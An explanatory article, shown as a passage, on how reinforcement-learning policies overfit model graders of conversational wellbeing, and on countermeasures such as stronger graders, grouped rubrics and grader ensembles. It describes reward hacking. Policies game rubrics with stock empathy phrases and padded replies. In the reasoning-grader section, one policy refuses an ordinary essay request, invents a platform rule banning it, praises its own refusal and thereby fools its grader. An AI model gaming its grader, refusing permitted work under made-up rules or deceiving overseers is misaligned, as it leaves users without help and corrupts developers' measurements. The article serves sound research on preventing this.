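# Countermeasures against policies that overfit model graders of conversational wellbeing

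## How a policy overfits a model grader of wellbeing, and how prevention is measured

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies, each reply receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by checking whether an answer matches or a test passes. Emotional support, counselling and everyday advice have no such check, so developers use a second language model to rate how well the conversation serves the user. The model in training is the *policy*, and the model that rates it is the *grader*. A policy trained long enough against one grader tends to drift towards replies that score well but help no more than before, or help less. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. It is also called *overfitting the grader*, because the policy has become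 fitted to the quirks of one grader.

Developers train current models in this way. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback on a bank of public general-knowledge and advice prompts. Most measurements of overfitting, though, come from neighbouring fields: medical answers, counselling replies, and empathy training with simulated users. How far these results apply to people's wellbeing must be judged case by case.

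### From a conversation to a reward

A *rollout* is a single reply or a whole conversation that is sampled from the policy and scored during training. In the simplest setup, developers take a recorded conversation with a real person, cut it off after one of the person's messages, and let the policy write the next reply. For longer rollouts, another language model plays the user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on empathy training, gave each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The simulator updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply, and the final score divided by 100 became the reward for the conversation.

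Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write a counsellor's replies. In their multi-turn runs, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The grader scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the mean score was the reward. The update then applied that single result to every reply, so a useful question in the second turn was treated the same as a hollow phrase in the fourth.

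The grader in that counselling work is a *reward model*, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of replies and outputs one number $r$ for each reply. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$ equals $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Nobody writes down what makes a reply good, so the number can reflect qualities that are hard to put into words as well as accidents of the training data.

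The alternative is a *judge*, a general-purpose language model with instructions and usually a *rubric*, which is a weighted list of criteria. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the judge returns a verdict $s_k(x,y)$ on each criterion $k$, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use the standard form of the reward, the share of the total weight that the reply collects:

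$$R(x,y) = \frac{w_1 s_1(x,y) + w_2 s_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K s_K(x,y)}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

Each criterion's weight reflects its importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has its rubric writer sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall categories, with pitfalls covering common mistakes. Some rubrics also give faults a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the absolute value of that weight to the reward when the reply avoids the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts the weight when the reply commits the fault, and clips the total to between 0 and 1.

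A reward alone does not say which replies to encourage, because 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, settles this by comparison. The policy writes a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt, and each reply's *advantage* is its distance from the group's mean reward $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

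$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The update raises the likelihood of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the likelihood of the rest. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division by $\sigma_R$. Either way, as Nathan Lambert stresses in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends only on how a reply compares with the other replies to the same prompt. If every reply in the group is mediocre, the update still raises the likelihood of the one with the best score.

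In an invented example, a user writes that her mother moved in three weeks ago, that she is up with her mother every night, and that her sister wants to put their mother in a home. The rubric rewards a reply for acknowledging how the user feels (weight 3), leaving the decision to her (weight 3), and offering help with the disrupted nights (weight 4). The policy generates four replies, and the last column shows the reward a more careful grader would have given each one.

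| Reply | Feelings (3) | Decision (3) | Nights (4) | Reward | Reward minus mean | Careful grader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds so hard, and your feelings are valid. Whatever you decide, I'm here for you." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| Asks which nights are worst and offers to work out a rota | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sympathises, then tells her to hire a night carer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
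| Sides with the sister | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The stock phrase wins by a wide margin because the grader counted "I'm here for you" as an offer of help with the nights. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.37, changes the advantages to +1.09, +0.27, +0.27 and −1.63 but keeps their order. An *overclaim* is a criterion that the training grader marks as met and a stronger grader rejects.

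Correcting the overclaim lowers the stock phrase's score to 0.6, below the two more useful replies, but the group mean also falls, to 0.5, so the phrase keeps a small positive advantage. It fails the most heavily weighted criterion but makes up most of the loss on the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. It results from the weighted sum, regardless of who does the grading.

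One such update does little harm, but the phrase fits almost any message from a troubled person, unlike the rota, which is specific to this one. Yang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fixed rubric, because a shortcut that satisfies a generic criterion is rewarded again at every step and on every prompt that shares the criterion. Something similar happened in the empathy training of Wang and colleagues, where policies that did not write out their reasoning first tended to settle on safe replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". The counselling policy of Baldo and colleagues came to open about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The word is harmless in any one reply, and a grader that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition.

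### Why wellbeing is a hard case

Such arithmetic applies to any rubric, but wellbeing poses an additional problem, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, a paper arguing that providers should offer an opt-in mode designed for users' long-term good. They define wellbeing as how far a conversation supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, beyond their mood in the moment. The evidence for it would be less regret, progress towards a goal, better relationships or more accurate beliefs. All of these can appear days or weeks after the conversation, so the transcript doesn't record them. Training needs an immediate score for every rollout, so it uses features of the text, such as warmth and apparent helpfulness.

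Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and scores on single replies don't measure that delay. They propose opt-in follow-up days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, first for evaluation and, once validated, for training. They concede that such data would be sparse, noisy and sensitive. The argument is conceptual and leaves open how large the gap is between signs in the text and later outcomes. It does establish that a better reading of the transcript cannot close that gap, because the transcript doesn't contain the needed information.

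Model graders can struggle even to read the cues in a conversation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators on 50 samples of everyday dialogue. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation with the annotators of only 0.34 for the intention behind a line and 0.35 for its style. The sample is small and the task was imitating human speech rather than providing support, but intention and style are close to what a wellbeing rubric covers.

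The reward used to update the policy is only indirectly tied to how the user is doing a month later. The conversation contains signs of the user's later wellbeing, the rubric describes those signs, and the grader interprets the rubric. Most countermeasures target the rubric's wording and the grader's interpretation of it.

### The rise and fall of the reference score

To detect overfitting, an experimenter needs a grader that the policy has not trained against. The *training grader* supplies the reward, and papers call its score the proxy. A *reference grader*, which is a stronger model or a panel of them, scores the same replies at intervals without influencing the updates. Papers call its score gold, though the term overstates its reliability. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies and describe it as a stronger reference, not ground truth. A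 reference grader can also drift away from human preferences as the policy changes, so the developers of Beam periodically recalibrated their evaluation judge against those preferences.

The main reason not to train on the better grader's scores is its price. Yang and colleagues' reference grader cost 20 times as much as their training grader. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained on the scores of a model with 3 billion parameters because calls to Claude Opus 4.5 were too expensive.

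Researchers often test a policy on prompts it was not trained on, to see whether any gain carries over. In medicine they usually use HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. HealthBench-Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult prompts.

In a typical training run, both scores rise at first because the policy really is improving and the grader rewards the improvement. The reference score then levels off and peaks while the training score keeps rising. After the peak, the reference score falls, sometimes slightly and sometimes below its level much earlier in training. Yang and colleagues measured this pattern in medical and scientific question answering, and Baldo and colleagues measured it in counselling.

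Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use Goodhart's law to explain why the grader's score stops reflecting quality. The law states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores do go with quality because the policy's replies resemble the text on which the grader is reliable. Continued optimization moves the policy towards unusual replies, which the grader has little basis for judging, and superficial features dominate the score.

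The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because a lenient training grader would produce a gap before any training. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the divergence between the scores, since a constant bias in either grader shifts its curve up or down but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a reference grader whose errors change as the policy changes could also produce this divergence, so they also check which criteria the training grader overclaims.

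None of this shows in the training score. In all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it, including the runs in which the reference score had peaked midway.

### Countermeasures and yardsticks

A developer who sees the curve bend has several options. Replacing a weak training grader with a stronger one removes some of the false credit. If several graders score each conversation, a trick has to work on more than one of them to earn the full reward. Rotating the rubric leaves a random part of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so no criterion is rewarded every time. A grader or rubric kept out of training doesn't change the reward but provides an independent check on the run. Penalties written during training lower the reward for habits that another language model has found in the policy's high-scoring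 replies. Retraining the grader on the policy's recent outputs, or rewriting the grader's rubric, closes loopholes that the policy has already found. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier copy, the *reference model*. In an expert audit, clinicians or other specialists read the highest-scoring conversations and look for faults that the grader missed.

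Comparing such different countermeasures requires common metrics. The simplest is the reference score at the end of training, which papers usually average over a late window to smooth out noise. Yang and colleagues use steps 400 to 600, and Baldo and colleagues use steps 150 to 200. Another metric is the best reference score reached at any point in training, which shows whether a countermeasure raises the peak score or only slows the decline.

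Overclaim is the third measure, and two papers calculate it with different denominators, so their percentages are not comparable. Yang and colleagues divide the overclaimed criteria by all criteria, which gives 1 out of 12, or 8%, in the example of the four replies. Mahmoud and colleagues count only criteria that the training grader has newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and calculate the share of those, by weight, that the whole panel rejects.

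The *recovered share* puts the end scores on one scale. Let $P_0$ be the best reference score of the run without the countermeasure, $E_0$ that run's end score, and $E_c$ the end score with the countermeasure:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{E_c - E_0}{P_0 - E_0}$$

As an invented example, suppose a plain run starts at 40 points, peaks at 60 at step 200 and ends at 50 at step 600, a late loss of 10 points. A countermeasure that ends at 56 recovers 60% of that loss, and one that ends at 63 recovers 130%. One that ends at 48 has a recovery of −20% because it ends below the plain run.

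Suppose the developer simply stops the plain run at step 200. The end score is then 60, and the recovered share is (60 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 100%. Stopping exactly at the peak always gives 100%, because $E_c$ and $P_0$ are then equal, so this is the baseline a countermeasure has to beat. A countermeasure with a recovered share of 60% may have reduced gaming a good deal and still have left the developer worse off than stopping earlier would have.

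The baseline is somewhat idealised, because finding the peak requires regular reference grading and the highest of many noisy readings tends to overstate its checkpoint's quality. A share slightly under 100% can therefore match early stopping in practice.

The measure can also overstate prevention. A countermeasure that only slowed learning to a third of its normal pace would be at step 600 where the plain run was at step 200, and would score 100% without having prevented anything. Yang and colleagues guard against this by checking that the reward on the training task rises as fast as in the plain run, and by extending some runs to see whether the decline was only postponed. The share is also very sensitive to error when the late loss is small. If the loss is one point, an error of half a point in $E_c$ changes the share by 50 percentage points. If the plain run never declines, there is no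 loss to recover, so only the end scores can be compared.

### What prevention costs

Prevention can require extra grading calls per rollout, extra training, and expert hours. The grading calls add up quickly because they recur throughout the run. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps on 512 rollouts each, so one extra call per rollout would add 102,400 calls, and replacing a single grader with a panel of three would add 204,800. The count also depends on how the judge works. Yang and colleagues have it check the whole rubric in a single call, whereas a separate call for every criterion would multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria. Calls to a stronger model also cost more, so a report of the number of calls should name the grader.

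Extra training means training a new reward model, running the policy a second time, or restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Expert time is the scarcest resource, and some of it is used before training begins. Physicians write the HealthBench rubrics, and the counselling reward model's roughly 30,000 training samples are based on annotations by clinical psychologists. Early stopping requires periodic reference grading to locate the peak, and the developer discards any training past that point, but it needs none of these other resources.

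## Replacing a weak grader with a stronger one

The obvious remedy for a policy that exploits its grader's mistakes is a grader that makes fewer of them. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training grader with a strong one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the weak grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as the strong grader. The two runs in each subject used the same rubrics and settings, so any difference between them comes from the grader or from chance. With only one run per combination of subject and grader, chance is hard to rule out for small differences.

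Before training, both graders checked the untrained policy's replies. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference panel's majority vote on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. False credit matters most because a policy can learn to exploit it. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate test on other models' replies, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts as well as the individual models on the panel did, and GPT-4o-mini scored about four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B on a 100-point agreement scale.

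### The exploitation rate

A gap between the training score and the reference score mixes old mistakes with new ones. The overclaim measure of Mahmoud and colleagues, which they call the *exploitation rate*, isolates what the policy is currently learning. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts. Let $A_t$ be the criteria that the training grader newly credits at checkpoint $t$, and $B_t$ those among them that all three panel members reject. If $W$ stands for the total weight of a set of criteria,

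$$\text{exploitation rate at } t = \frac{W(B_t)}{W(A_t)}$$

Suppose the training grader newly credits four criteria with weights 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the last two. Those two carry 6 of the 12 points of weight, so the rate is 50%. If one panel member accepts the criterion of weight 2, the rate drops to 4/12, or 33%. The rate is a conservative estimate because a credit counts toward it only if every panel member rejects the criterion.

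With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly gained credit that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are much higher than the graders' ordinary error rates because they cover only newly gained credit, where mistakes are concentrated.

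Using a more capable policy did not stop it from exploiting the weak grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reference scores were higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The panel and the training graders all worked from the same rubrics, so an outside check is useful. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded against the physicians' criteria, the two medical runs separated clearly (scores out of 100):

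| Training grader | Untrained | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4 | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4 | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 |

The weak-grader run lost about 19% of its gain, according to the paper's checkpoint scores, although the paper reports a quarter. The strong grader's recovered share is about 250%, but this figure is inflated because the weak-grader run's late loss was only 1.5 points. Early stopping gives a clearer comparison, since the strong-grader run finished 2.3 points above the weak-grader run's best checkpoint. The stronger grader both delayed the decline and kept the policy learning for longer.

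### The mistakes that graders make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training grader was wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three types. The criteria and replies below are invented and use the earlier example of the woman who is up every night with her mother.

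| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Acknowledges her exhaustion and asks what help she has | "You must be exhausted." |
| Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | Tells her that the decision about the care home is hers | Lists arguments for and against the home |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact point | 29.4% | Suggests asking her sister to take some of the nights | "Talking to family can really help." |

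Both graders had explicit instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Giving credit despite a missing part was still the most common specific mistake, at 33% of all cases. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. A stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, so a policy trained against it has fewer chances to exploit them.

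A rubric writer could address the largest category by splitting each compound criterion in two. "Acknowledges her exhaustion" and "asks what help she has" are easier to check separately. But the sympathetic phrase alone would then legitimately earn half the credit, which leads to a problem that no grader can fix.

### Grader error and rubric omission

HealthBench is itself a rubric, so a rising HealthBench score doesn't show whether the replies are better in ways that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel's three models compare replies from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the untrained model's replies on 500 prompts. The models favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

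The panel also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating dropped by about one point. The replies nearly tripled in length, from roughly 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

These results separate two sources of false progress. *Grader error* occurs when the grader credits a reply with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet. An experimenter can measure this by keeping the rubric and changing the grader. *Rubric omission* occurs when a reply is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover, even if every verdict is correct. An experimenter can reveal this by having the same judges evaluate the replies without the rubric.

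Suppose a wellbeing rubric rewards a reply for naming the user's feelings, offering options and closing with a question. A 900-word reply that does all this while flattering the user and agreeing with every complaint about her sister would earn full marks from a grader that applies the rubric perfectly. Changing only the grader, or using a panel of graders, leaves that reward in place. Removing it requires changing the rubric, the way its verdicts are combined, or the rest of the training objective.

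The omissions had a pattern, with about 90% of the weight in these rubrics going to things a reply should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The steepest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A rubric for emotional support could easily have the same slant, since "suggests professional help" is simpler to write down than all the ways a reply can be intrusive or glib. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so, as they acknowledge, the evidence that this slant is the cause is correlational.

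The size of the reversal may also be overstated. The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate reply. These instructions penalize the kind of reply the policy had learned to produce. On HealthBench prompts, the reversal was in the same direction but smaller: the overall rating fell by about a quarter of a point, and the judges chose the untrained model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

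A stronger grader also reduced this damage. Without the rubric, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in the weak-grader medical run and by 0.95 in the strong-grader run. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. None of the four trained policies beat its starting point in this comparison.

### Why adding up criteria makes omissions worse

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offered a different explanation for the same reversal. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts and measured their *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each case, the kind of checklist the policy trains on. Appropriateness is the score on separate physicians' criteria, held out of training, for whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

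With the usual weighted sum, coverage in the smaller model rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell by 20 points within the first 50 steps. In one test conversation, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy answered with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying an emergency referral in verbose text.

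The cause is the compensation that a weighted sum allows. If the policy meets criterion $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected reward and the gain from improving on that criterion are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_k} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The gain from meeting a criterion depends only on its weight. A correct judgment about urgency and a reminder to drink water add the same amount to the score if they have equal weight, although the first needs clinical reasoning and the second is very easy to produce. Training therefore favours the criteria that are easier to meet.

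The incentive is visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the unnecessary test are within the noise.

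Their alternative, Protocol-level Rubrics or *ProRubric*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group counts only if the reply meets all of its criteria. Writing $W_g$ for the total weight of group $g$ and assuming that the policy meets each criterion independently, the gain from improving on criterion $k$ in that group becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_k} = \frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h} \prod_{j \in g,\, j \neq k} p_j$$

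The expected reward for meeting an easy criterion is now proportional to the policy's chance of meeting the harder criteria in the same group. ProRubric also adds a *failure clause* to each group, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit. A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph once, before training. The grader then gives a single verdict on each paragraph.

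Suppose we score the four invented replies to the exhausted daughter with "leaves the decision to her" (weight 3) and "helps with the nights" (weight 4) as one group, and "acknowledges her feelings" (weight 3) on its own. A careful grader gives the stock phrase 0.3, the reply with the rota 0.7, the reply that tells her to hire a carer 0.3, and the last reply 0. The mean is 0.325, so the stock phrase falls just below average and training no longer reinforces it. Under the plain sum, it stayed slightly above average even with the careful grader. But grouping doesn't remove the need for an accurate grader, because a grader that counts "I'm here for you" as help with the nights still gives the stock phrase 1.0.

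*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports these averages over three training runs for the smaller model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Recovered share of appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | – |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 0% |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38% |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |
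| Weighted sum plus a criterion on staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 | 29% |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 61% |

The recovered share uses the untrained model's appropriateness score as the peak, because the plain run never scored higher. Early stopping would therefore mean not training at all, which would also give up the gain in coverage.

On the medical results, ProRubric recovers a little over a third of the loss, but so does the much simpler step of having the grader read the entire checklist and return one score from 1 to 10. The elaborate grouping is therefore hard to justify on these results alone. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points on its own. In science, where the criteria demand actual derivations, ProRubric recovered clearly more than the simpler options. Shortening the replies had almost no effect, and a run with replies 42% shorter reached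 27.1.

The row with the added criterion is relevant to the disagreement with Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed what the rubrics left out. Adding a single criterion, which required the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as regrouping did, and combining the two recovered more than either alone. Omission and addition both seem to contribute, though the result overstates the benefit of the added criterion because that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

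One baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on ready-made answers that were each the best of six by rubric score, did better still. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model, with HealthBench coverage about equal to ProRubric's. The rubric selected good examples but was not a target for continued optimization. This method also had drawbacks, including a 12-point drop for the larger model on a test of graduate-level science questions.

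All of this evidence comes from single answers to medical questions, graded by a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), and agreed least on complex responses. The closest evidence for everyday conversation is a run on general chat prompts, scored on a different set of appropriateness criteria. The weighted sum lowered scores by 7.1 points and ProRubric lowered them by 0.3, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy. The collapse in medicine therefore does not reliably predict results for every kind of advice. It is most relevant to rubrics that reward mentioning things, as many checklists for supportive replies would.

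### Graders that reason before scoring

A grader can also become stronger by writing out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their reference grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong training grader in the medical and science runs. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller graders. Some learned to output the score directly, while others first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps, using the small graders' scores.

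Every policy trained with a direct-scoring grader overfitted to it. Increasing the grader's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally postponed the decline and raised the peak. Giving the largest grader rubrics written by the reference grader did not prevent the decline.

With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. By the usual measures this would count as a complete success, because the recovered share would be far above 100%.

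In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker announcing the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning that specific request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the reply a 9. The researchers manually inspected more than 100 replies and found the same strategy throughout.

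For this policy, at least, the reference score rose because of deception, not better help. Liu and colleagues had already told the grader to look for manipulative content and score it very low. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this trick, but it still worked. The trick also worked on a grader from outside the experiment. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of several frontier models of the time. The policies that started from two other models did not match that result.

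Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict how the policies would behave. After training, the direct-scoring grader with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference grader about as well as the reasoning graders did (87.8 on a 100-point scale, against 85.9 and 89.3), yet the policies trained against it behaved very differently from those trained against the reasoning graders. The effect depended on imitating the reference grader's reasoning, since reasoning graders trained without that step led to the familiar rise and fall. The imitation may have passed on the reference grader's blind spots along with its judgment, so that policies trained against the imitating graders learned to fool the reference grader.

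This complicates the good results for GPT-OSS-120B as a training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had more protection, with a separate rubric for every prompt and a reference panel of models from three companies. But their main runs lasted only about 475 steps, and the sudden jump in the other experiment came later. It is unknown whether longer training would have uncovered a similar trick. An emotional-support policy that learned to refuse politely and praise itself for refusing would be useless to the person writing to it, and a reference score alone might not reveal the failure.

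### What a stronger grader costs

Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini but give no figure. However, public prices per token are lower for GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The price aggregator modelcompare.dev's *GPT-4o mini* page lists GPT-OSS-120B at $0.03 and $0.17.

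The cost of grading also depends on how much the grader writes. One of the medical runs involves about a million gradings (12,519 prompts, 16 replies each, five passes). If each call reads 3,000 tokens and GPT-4o-mini writes 500, the run costs about $750. GPT-OSS-120B with another 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, roughly what the most thorough graders of Liu and colleagues used, would cost about $345. It would cost more than GPT-4o-mini only if it wrote more than about 3,900 tokens per verdict.

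Developers who host the grader themselves need hardware to run it. For runs of around 120 hours, Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 graphics processors to train the policy and reserved another 32 for their reasoning graders, even though these graders had no more than 8 billion parameters.

At hosted prices, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B can save money, but moving to a frontier model is expensive. At the GPT-5.5 prices listed on modelcompare.dev ($5.00 per million input tokens and $30.00 per million output tokens), the same million calls with 500 tokens of output each would cost about $30,000.

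## Scoring each conversation with several graders

A policy that trains against one grader, however strong, has one fixed set of mistakes to exploit. How much extra graders help depends on the rule for combining their scores and, more importantly, on whether their weaknesses differ.

### Five ways to combine the scores

Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be the scores that $m$ graders give the same reply. The simplest reward is their mean, $\bar{R}$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

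$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

The sum, divided by $m$, is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. A fourth rule is the harmonic mean, $m / (1/R_1 + \dots + 1/R_m)$, which lies between the minimum and the ordinary mean and drops sharply when any score is close to zero. The fifth is a veto, in which a rejection by any one grader cancels the reward or removes the reply from training, regardless of the other scores.

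In the earlier example of the woman who is up every night with her mother, the careless grader gave the stock phrase ("I'm here for you") 1.0 and the careful grader gave it 0.6. Both gave 0.7 to the reply that offered to work out a rota. Suppose three graders score these two replies, with $\lambda = 1$ and a veto that sets the reward to zero if any grader finds no help with the nights. If only one grader is careless, the stock phrase receives 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. The last column shows the opposite mistake, where one grader overlooks the rota and gives that reply 0.3.

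| Rule | Stock phrase, one grader fooled | Stock phrase, all three fooled | Rota, graded correctly | Rota, one grader too harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.698 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Veto, otherwise mean | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

With the careless grader alone, the stock phrase beat the rota by 0.3. Taking the mean only reduces that lead to 0.03. The mean would need five graders, with only one fooled, to put the rota ahead. The variance penalty barely puts the rota ahead, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the stock phrase would still lead at 0.72. The minimum and the veto are the most reliable against a single fooled grader, but they do the most damage when a single grader is wrongly strict.

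None of these rules helps if the phrase fools all three graders. Every rule then returns 1.0. The scores have zero variance, so the penalty for disagreement is also zero, even though all three graders are wrong.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with taking the minimum of several reward models' scores. Training on pairs of replies fixes only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its preferences. If one model scores two replies 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 2, the minimum always equals the second model's score, and the first model has no influence. The paper addresses this with an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Judges that score a rubric from 0 to 1 don't have this arbitrary constant, although a lenient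 judge still has little influence under the minimum.

### The first tests with reward models

Coste and colleagues borrowed their design from earlier work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large reward model stands in for human annotators. This reference grader, which had 7 billion parameters in Coste and colleagues' experiment, chose between pairs of replies to general instructions. The researchers trained five small reward models, of 44 million parameters each, on those choices. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers also flipped 25% of the choices, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

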